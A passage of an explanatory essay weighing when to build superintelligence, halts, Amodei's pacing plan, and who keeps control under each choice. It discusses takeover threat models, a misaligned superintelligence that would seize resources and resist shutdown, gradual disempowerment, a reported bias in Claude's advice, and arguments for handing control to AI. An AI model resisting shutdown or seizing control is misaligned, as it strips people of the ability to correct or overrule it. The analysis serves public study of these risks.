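| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

If safety work progresses very slowly, it is better to launch early unless the risk is extreme, because waiting achieves little while people keep dying. If it progresses very fast, a wait of a few years is enough to finish most of it. The remaining risk can be high even at the best time to launch. For example, if the risk starts at 50 percent and safety work cuts it by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is after nine years, when the risk is still about 19 percent.

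If expert-level AI halved the death rate during a halt, the best delay for a starting risk of 20 percent, with the same safety progress, would rise from eight months to more than six years. Bostrom doubts that AI just below superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then have to reach patients worldwide. That is a good reason to expect little reduction in deaths in the first year or two of a halt, but a decade would leave time for both trials and distribution.

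The best time to launch also depends on a person's age. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, someone who expects to live ten more years should want to wait about four months, and someone who expects to live 60 more should want to wait nearly 13 years. Sick and poor people have less to lose from an early launch, and Bostrom thinks giving their interests extra weight would favour moving faster.

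Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers build a system capable enough to matter, because researchers can then study that system directly. He advises reaching that point quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. A halt at human-expert level resembles this pause but might come too early. Bostrom's models don't separate human-level AI from superintelligence, and researchers who stop at human level might learn little about the dangers particular to superintelligence.

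Leaving out future generations also makes a large difference. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned to analyse their interests but left this out because of length. He argued in 2003 that if future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely.

### What the estimates of takeover assume

None of these models can be used to calculate how likely a catastrophe is, and the published estimates measure different things. Paul Christiano said in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. His forecast combines the chance that somebody builds dangerous AI by then with the chance that it then takes over. If those chances were 80 and 50 percent, the combined risk would be 40 percent. A halt would reduce the chance that dangerous AI is built, and alignment research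 would reduce the chance that it takes over if built.

Kokotajlo also gives different figures for different questions. In 2024 he told The New York Times that AI had a 70 percent chance of destroying or catastrophically harming humanity. His 15 percent figure is for a world that adopts Plan A, and it includes the risk from the superintelligence that developers build after the halt. Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain of extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Mowshowitz thinks full automation of AI research within about a year would probably kill everyone, but he stresses governments or companies could still stop it.

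Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who describe AI as a normal technology, are much less worried about takeover. They expect businesses and governments to adopt AI slowly and to keep control of it with familiar methods, such as audits and limits on what a system may do. This assumes people will use those methods even when it is cheaper to let AI act alone. METR's findings are some evidence against slow progress inside AI companies, but little evidence about how quickly hospitals or armies will hand decisions to AI.

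Estimates of the chance of takeover also can't be used directly in the models above, which concern extinction. Bostrom points out that misaligned AI might seize control without killing everyone. If a takeover killed half of humanity on average, a 30 percent chance of takeover would count as a 15 percent risk in his calculation. That calculation would ignore the survivors' loss of freedom, which many people would regard as a catastrophe in itself.

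### Why companies and countries keep going

Many people who accept that the risk is high still want to continue, because they expect someone else to build superintelligence if they stop. A company that slows down alone may lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. If those rivals are also less careful, slowing down could make the world more dangerous. Amodei gives a similar reason for Anthropic's existence, arguing that refusing to build AI could leave it to authoritarian powers.

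A leading company can safely slow down only for as long as its lead lasts. Bostrom likes this kind of pause because it needs no new government powers and ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the lead is now only a few months, and that it isn't clear which company is ahead.

Faster research might change how long a leading AI company can pause before its rivals catch up. If the leader advances at twice the old pace while its rivals keep to that pace, its lead grows each year by a year's worth of ordinary progress, so it could pause for longer. If the rivals speed up equally, a company with a six-month lead could still pause for only six months, and its rivals would make twice as much progress in that time as before. Amodei reports that AI is speeding up research across the industry, so the second case seems more likely.

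This competition is partly why there is secrecy around METR's assessment. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details could show other companies how to go faster. If he is right, publishing the best evidence for slowing down could speed up AI development.

The United States and China may also each fear that the other would use superintelligence to dominate it militarily. This is a strong argument against stopping alone, but a weak one against a joint halt that inspectors can verify. The argument also depends on the winner being able to control its superintelligence. Winning the race would not give either government what it wanted if the likely result were an AI that obeyed nobody.

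Bostrom thinks two closely matched countries might agree to suspend large training runs temporarily and let inspectors confirm that their biggest data centres were idle. But he worries that a pause with exceptions for national security would move AI work into the military, where it would have less public oversight and perhaps less competent safety research.

### Pacing as a middle course

Amodei's proposal for pacing, published in September 2026, tries to slow development without giving up a company's commercial position or America's lead. He says explicitly that it does not mean halting training or technical progress. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

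1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like that of an employee. The evaluators check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks.
2. AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination would be legally difficult and would need government support.
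3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors. That step lets outsiders watch but doesn't limit how fast the company may go. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Amodei called for a slowdown during the same period in which METR found the company speeding up. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, in what could be the largest such sale ever.

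METR's assessment gives some idea of what the first step could achieve. The team had more access than it expected, chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions. But it worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models. Anthropic could also decline requests and redact what METR published. Evaluators under Amodei's plan would need wider powers for the public to be able to check whether a company has kept its promises. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the full report.

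A limit on speed would also have to be strict to gain the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. If Anthropic's present pace is twice its old one and would bring models to critical capability levels in one year, returning to the old pace would give one extra year. To gain two, the company would have to slow to two-thirds of the old pace, and its competitors would have to slow down too.

To enforce a legal speed limit, regulators would need to measure the pace of AI development. Using the same test scores, one analyst could calculate that Anthropic had sped up by a tenth and another that its pace had almost tripled. Regulators would need a much more precise measure, and companies would have a strong incentive to argue for whichever method made them look slowest.

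## Who stays in charge under each choice

A speed limit would also leave open who is in charge at the end. People often ask whether humans would remain the dominant species, but that is too vague to settle. Ants outnumber people and bacteria outweigh them, and nobody thinks either runs the world. Three narrower questions are easier to check:

- Decisions: do people make the laws, dismiss leaders and choose between war and peace, and does what they decide then happen?
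- Resources and force: do people control the chips, factories, land and weapons?
- Reversal: if people disliked the result, could they take back the work and powers they had given to AI?

The three checks can give different answers. A ten-year-old who inherits a shipping company owns its ships but makes none of its decisions, and a British monarch signs every law without choosing any of them. A dictatorship could pass all three checks, so it also matters how many people share control.

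### Chimpanzees and people

A common argument is that if humans control other apes because humans are more intelligent, then a superintelligence would control humans. Fewer than 300,000 chimpanzees remain in the wild, and their survival depends on what people decide about forests and hunting. People didn't have to hate chimpanzees for this to happen. Bostrom made the same point about gorillas in *Superintelligence*, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls it the gorilla problem.

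*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) also argues that there is no reason to expect AI progress to stop at human level by itself. Within a year, AI went from losing every match against professional Go players to winning every match against the best of them.

Go also exposes a gap in the argument. Programs have played it better than any human for almost a decade, yet people still write the rules, run the tournaments and turn the programs off. Skill gives control only if it brings money, weapons or influence, and skill at Go brings a program none of these. Bensinger and his colleagues at MIRI avoid the gap by defining superintelligence as AI that also far surpasses humans in economic and military ability.

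Human history is mixed evidence for the premise that greater intelligence brings control. People have had brains about as large as ours for about 300,000 years, but for most of that time they were a rare animal with stone tools. They came to control the planet through language, cooperation and knowledge passed down through generations. Among people, the most intelligent seldom rule. The physicists at Los Alamos understood the atomic bomb far better than Harry Truman did, but Truman decided to use it. This is only slightly reassuring about superintelligence, because the gap between a physicist and a president is tiny compared with the gap between a person and a chimpanzee.

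People also have advantages over AI that chimpanzees never had over humans. People design AI, and they can study its internal workings, write laws for it and cut off its electricity, at least until AI runs the laboratories, courts and power stations.

If humans gained control through cooperation and shared knowledge, halting AI at human-expert level may not be enough to keep them in charge. A halt would prevent a large gap in intelligence, but copies of a human-expert AI could still outnumber people, think faster and share what they learned almost instantly.

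### Work and income during a halt

In Plan A, the share of Americans in paid work falls from about 62 percent in 2027 to 8 percent in 2036–37, a year or two into the halt. The rest live on a citizens' dividend, which the government pays from what AIs and robots produce. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that people would feel incredibly wealthy and that robots would build new apartments for anyone who wanted a home. He also expects today's political factions to break up and new ones to form around different questions.

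Humans would formally pass all three checks. Voters would still elect governments, people would own the machines, and governments could order them turned off. Experts could also still judge any single thing an AI had done.

The dividend is a weak point. At $45,000 a year for each of about 340 million Americans, it would cost $15 trillion, more than twice what the federal government spent in 2024. It would also be nearly all of most households' income, and they would have no wage to fall back on if a government cut it. Workers today can strike or move to another employer, but under Plan A only 8 percent of Americans would still work, and AI could probably do most of their jobs.

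Kokotajlo fears that governments would care less about citizens who are "just mouths to feed". Retired people are a partial counterexample, since they do little paid work and cost governments a lot, but politicians court them because they vote. However, governments still need the workers who support those pensioners, and most of those workers expect to retire too. No democracy has yet had to look after a population in which nine out of ten people weren't needed for work.

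### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose control without any AI trying to take it. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well because they can't run without people. Once AI can fill a role, it no longer needs a person, and companies or countries that keep humans in it fall behind those that don't.

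About 60 percent of American output goes to workers, and household spending equals about 70 percent of output. Businesses make what people want because people have money to spend. If AI does the work, money stops flowing to workers and businesses have less reason to serve them. Employers also pay payroll taxes and minimum wages for people but not for AI. Students who expect AI to take over a profession stop training for it, which gives employers another reason to automate.

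People could lose influence this way while getting richer. Suppose dividends start at half of national output and grow by 20 percent a year, while output doubles every year. After five years, people receive two and a half times as much money, but their share of output has fallen from 50 percent to about 4 percent. The rest of the output might go into more chips and factories. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of loss relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

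All of these economic changes could happen without superintelligence. An AI that manages a company as well as a good human manager, for less money, is enough. Expert-level systems could also make markets too fast and complicated for people to follow, because copies of them could trade at many times human speed.

Culture depends on people to create and spread it, so a belief that ruins its holders tends to die out with them. This limits how harmful beliefs can become, but the limit weakens if AIs also create and spread beliefs. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and other companies' models later produced the same character after a few lines of prompting.

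AI companions could also change what people believe, because they are always patient and available, and many people have no friend like that. One reader of Plan A asked what would happen once believers could tell an AI assistant to keep them faithful to their religion. Some believers would surely do this, others might copy them to show loyalty, and the views of both groups could become very hard to change.

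Superintelligence might matter more for culture than for the economy, because it could be far more persuasive than any human. But social media companies already find addictive content by testing many versions on huge numbers of users, and copies of an expert-level AI could run many more of these tests.

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues compare an AI-funded government to states that live on oil revenue, which can ignore their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a new source of revenue like this, though Norway still needed its citizens to work.

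Soldiers and police can refuse to fire on a crowd, and rulers who mistreat their own soldiers' families risk a coup. Robots and automated surveillance would remove both restraints. This would require reliable machines and many copies of an AI to watch the cameras, but no more intelligence than a competent officer has. Expert-level copies could also write so much law that citizens could not follow it without AI help.

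Protecting people's control in one area can weaken it in another. A government dividend replaces lost wages, but it leaves people dependent on a government that is ceasing to need them. A government that regulates AI-made culture to protect people gains power over what they read.

A halt would therefore leave almost all of these mechanisms in place, but it would make them easier to manage. *Why do we need social singularity? (2026)*, a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. During a halt, a parliament could spend three years writing rules for AI judges and still be regulating the same kind of AI when it finished. Adoption would continue, though, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

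### Shares, votes and personal AI

One reply is that people don't need jobs to keep economic power if they own the machines. A shareholder can vote on what a company does and sell the shares, while someone who receives a government dividend can only spend it. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Ho, 2026) sorts the main proposals for sharing wealth with everyone once AI can do human work.

AI companies have made proposals of both kinds. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, Anthropic wants capital accounts and wage insurance now, more unemployment insurance if job losses reach the level of a recession, and basic-income payments only if losses go far beyond that level. *Sam Altman Says AI Will Soon Cause Widespread Job Loss* (Small, 2026) describes OpenAI's plan for a national fund, partly paid for by AI companies, that would send money directly to citizens.

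Anthropic's order makes sense for control as well as for cost, because people would own capital before they lost their wages. But the accounts would have to be large. Households with 5 percent of the shares in AI companies would gain a lot from growth, but other shareholders could still outvote them on every decision. Ownership also lasts only while courts and police enforce it, so a government with a robot army could take the shares back.

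Votes and laws face the same difficulty, but they are still valuable. A country could require a human judge in every criminal trial and a human officer responsible for every order to use force. During a halt, these judges and officers could be as capable as the AI advising them. Keeping people in these posts would slow decisions and cost money, and a country might not accept slower armed forces unless its rivals did too. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest measuring human influence, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes. Voters could then see that people were losing control while they could still respond.

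People could also have their own AIs. If a country had a billion copies, it could assign one to each of 340 million people and still have 660 million for business and government. A personal AI could read every new law, challenge an unfair decision and negotiate with a company's AI. A halt would help, because nobody could buy a much smarter AI. If AI kept improving, companies and governments would probably get the newest systems first, and a citizen's AI might not be able to compete with them. But a personal AI helps only if it is loyal to its user, and most people would have to trust the company that trained it.

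### Control by a few people

Even if AI stays under human control, only a few people might hold that control. The AI Futures Project expects that if companies in a race did align their AIs, a tiny group, or even one person, would command the world's only superintelligences for some months. The AIs would offer this group various plans, some of which would amount to taking over the world.

A halt would prevent that army, but a coup might not need it. Would-be dictators have always needed thousands of people to cooperate, and those people could refuse. In Plan A, America has 80 million robots in 2032. One in 60 of them would match the number of people serving full-time in the US armed forces today, about 1.3 million. The robots would mostly be building things, but anyone who could change their software might be able to arm some of them.

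AI companies could gain power over information sooner. Kokotajlo described an experiment in which people asked Anthropic's Claude to help them choose between a job they cared about and one that paid more. Claude favoured the better-paid job more when it was at Anthropic than when it was at OpenAI. The effect was not large, but even a small bias can matter in a close election. If one voter in 300 had switched from Biden to Trump in 2020, Trump would have won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin. A company that biased its AI on purpose would be hard to catch, because each answer could look reasonable.

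Under Plan A, outsiders could check the published training research for signs that AIs have hidden loyalties. Kokotajlo compares this openness to the list of ingredients on food. Plan A also spreads AI among dozens of companies in several countries. Suppose anyone who controls more than half of a country's robots could seize power. The chief executive of a company that ran 60 percent of them could do it alone. If 20 companies ran 5 percent each, at least 11 would have to join the plot, and any of them could expose it.

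Spreading AI among 20 companies gives much less protection against a president who can give orders to all of them. One defence is to train AIs to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers should. But humans don't fully control an AI that can disobey a president, and it would have to decide during a crisis which orders were legal. The safest arrangement is probably to keep enough human soldiers and officials that no leader can do without them, even if machines would be cheaper.

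The danger between countries is a sudden change in military strength. Kokotajlo asks what Vladimir Putin would do if American companies were taking Russia's jobs and American AI might find a way to stop Russia's nuclear weapons within months. Putin might decide to fight while he still could. A halt reduces this fear because a country six months behind could reach the same level of AI and stay there. But a country with ten times as many robots and chips would still have an enormous advantage. Countries that make neither robots nor chips would depend on a stronger ally, much as many do now for nuclear protection.

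### If developers continue

Humans would fail all three checks if a superintelligence were misaligned. It would make the decisions, take the resources it needed and resist any attempt to turn it off. Few people claim that humans could regain control afterwards.

If a superintelligence is aligned, who stays in charge depends largely on whom it obeys. If it obeys a company or a president, that company or president would have more power than anyone in history. If it obeys an elected government, people would formally still make the binding decisions, but they would rely on its advice, and no human could check the reasoning behind that advice. They could order it to shut down, and it would comply, but their decision to do so would depend largely on what it told them.

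The other possibility is that people let a superintelligence rule. Critics call support for this "handoverism". In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) writes that many people in San Francisco's AI industry regard rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. She quotes an essay in which Alexander says that if people had satisfied themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose the direction for itself and humanity. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent, and when most of humanity would have agreed to be ruled by it.

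The question became a public dispute in November 2026. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), a lecture by an OpenAI strategist, discussed how people could keep control of their institutions. A week later, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that many inside Anthropic thought humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wants AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", even if that means some loss of efficiency or security.

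In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) thinks Amodei's earlier writing and other Anthropic leaders' statements suggest that he supports handing power to AI. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports a handover, though the idea is extremely unpopular with the public. The percentage is one person's estimate, and supporters may have quite different amounts of power in mind.

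OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI still wants to build smarter AI, so these limits would be adjustable. Regulators would find them as hard to measure as the threshold for a halt at human-expert level.

In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that any of these companies has a workable alternative. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, wants people to use aligned AIs to monitor the others and keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. This would require a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set. Mowshowitz concludes that not building superintelligence is the only way to avoid a handover without ending up with something at least as bad. His argument is persuasive about the long run, because a government competing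 with rivals that let a superintelligence decide can keep making its own decisions only by accepting worse ones.

### Plan A's own handover

Plan A has this problem too, because it ends with people handing control to AI systems in 2040. Teslo calls the plan the most concrete account of a handover. Unlike in a race, people would have spent years testing the AIs first, and they could wait longer.

One reader found it hard to believe that humans could still refuse the handover after ten years with millions of human-level AIs. This objection does not require any AI to have seized power. By 2040, AIs would be advising every government, running most factories and doing most of the research on whether AIs can be trusted. Even officials who wanted to refuse the handover would probably ask an AI about the consequences.

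Defenders of Plan A can answer that it keeps refusal physically possible. Several countries hold switches that can turn off each other's chips, independently trained AIs check one another, and a halt keeps all of them near human level. These safeguards are much better than anything in a race, but people still might not manage after using the switches. For example, if a country stopped training doctors when the robots arrived and each doctor worked for 35 years, it would lose about a seventh of them to retirement during a five-year halt and more than half during a 20-year one. Those who remained would be out of practice. Governments could prevent this by paying people to learn and practise essential jobs, and by running a city without AI for a week every year to see what failed.

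People who refuse to hand over control to AI one year can still do so later, but once they hand it over, they may not be able to take it back. If there were a 10 percent chance of a handover each year, the chance of one within 20 years would be 88 percent.

In the scenario's epilogue, everyone on Earth receives tickets to a share of outer space, on average about one ten-billionth of everything humanity can reach. The tickets would make people extremely rich and could spread ownership more evenly than any economy has. But after the handover, the tickets would have value only if the AIs kept honouring them. One response to the epilogue warns against accepting a permanent underclass, even a rich one.

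### Whether human rule matters in itself

Not everyone thinks losing control to AI would be bad. The economist Robin Hanson regards advanced AIs as a kind of descendant. Human values have changed greatly over the centuries and would keep changing even without AI, so he sees no special reason to insist that the future belong to beings with our bodies. Barnett also denies that being succeeded by AIs would in itself be a loss. On this view, what matters is whether the future contains minds whose lives go well, whatever their species.

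Some go further and welcome human extinction. Teslo describes an essay in which Ginevra Lily Davis sees people as an intermediate step whose purpose was to create AI. Elon Musk has called the spread of superintelligence to the stars a great success for humanity, which he described as a "biological bootloader".

The case for AI successors relies on AIs having experiences that can go well or badly, and nobody knows whether they do. If they don't, replacing people with them would leave a universe full of activity that benefits no one. Even if they do, the first superintelligence built in a race might have no goals that Hanson or Barnett would value. People who are alive now also have their own interests, which a better future for somebody else wouldn't satisfy. And AIs that replaced people by force would differ from children, whom parents expect to succeed them peacefully.

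Others object to AI rule even if the AI is kind and people live well. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) rejects a future in which machines do everything essential and people enjoy the results. He gives the example of a friend who set a world record in the computer game Pokémon Blue by prompting Claude for a couple of days, though he had never played that kind of run. The record was real, but the friend had done very little of what made it impressive. Supporters of a handover could reply that people still play chess against one another long after computers surpassed them. That reply works for games, which people play for their own sake, but it works less well for governing, because a parliament whose decisions make no difference is not governing.

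This disagreement affects how valuable a halt is. Someone who thinks people must keep control of their own future would value a halt even if superintelligence would be safe. On Hanson's or Barnett's view, a long halt could prevent the existence of successors whose lives would be worth having. If expert-level copies have experiences, a halt also means that billions of them work without pay or a vote, so people would need a justification for staying in control beyond being human. A temporary halt delays superintelligence but keeps both futures possible, whereas extinction or an irreversible handover would end the choice for everyone.

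### The choices compared

A shutdown passes the three checks most easily. People would still do most jobs, serve in armies and know how to run things without AI. It wouldn't protect them from ordinary dictators, and enforcement could give governments a lot of power over computers. Some gradual disempowerment would continue, since companies could keep using existing AI to replace workers and influence voters.

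The table compares the choices while each lasts, and treats a halt with widely shared power separately from one that a few people dominate.

| Choice | Who makes binding decisions | Who controls resources and force | Could humans reverse course? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Governments and voters | People, with little help from machines | Yes |
| Halt, power widely shared | Governments and voters, relying on AI advice | Many owners and governments, through AIs and robots | Yes at first, but less easily each year |
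| Halt, power concentrated | A few leaders | The same leaders, through AIs and robots | Those leaders could, but most people couldn't |
| Plan A after the 2040 handover | Trusted AIs | AIs, while people keep property rights | Only if the AIs allow it |
| Continue, superintelligence obeys people | Whoever it obeys | Whoever it obeys | Yes, if those people want to and it keeps obeying |
| Continue, aligned superintelligence rules | The superintelligence | The superintelligence | Only if it allows it |
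| Continue, misaligned superintelligence | The superintelligence | The superintelligence | Almost certainly not |
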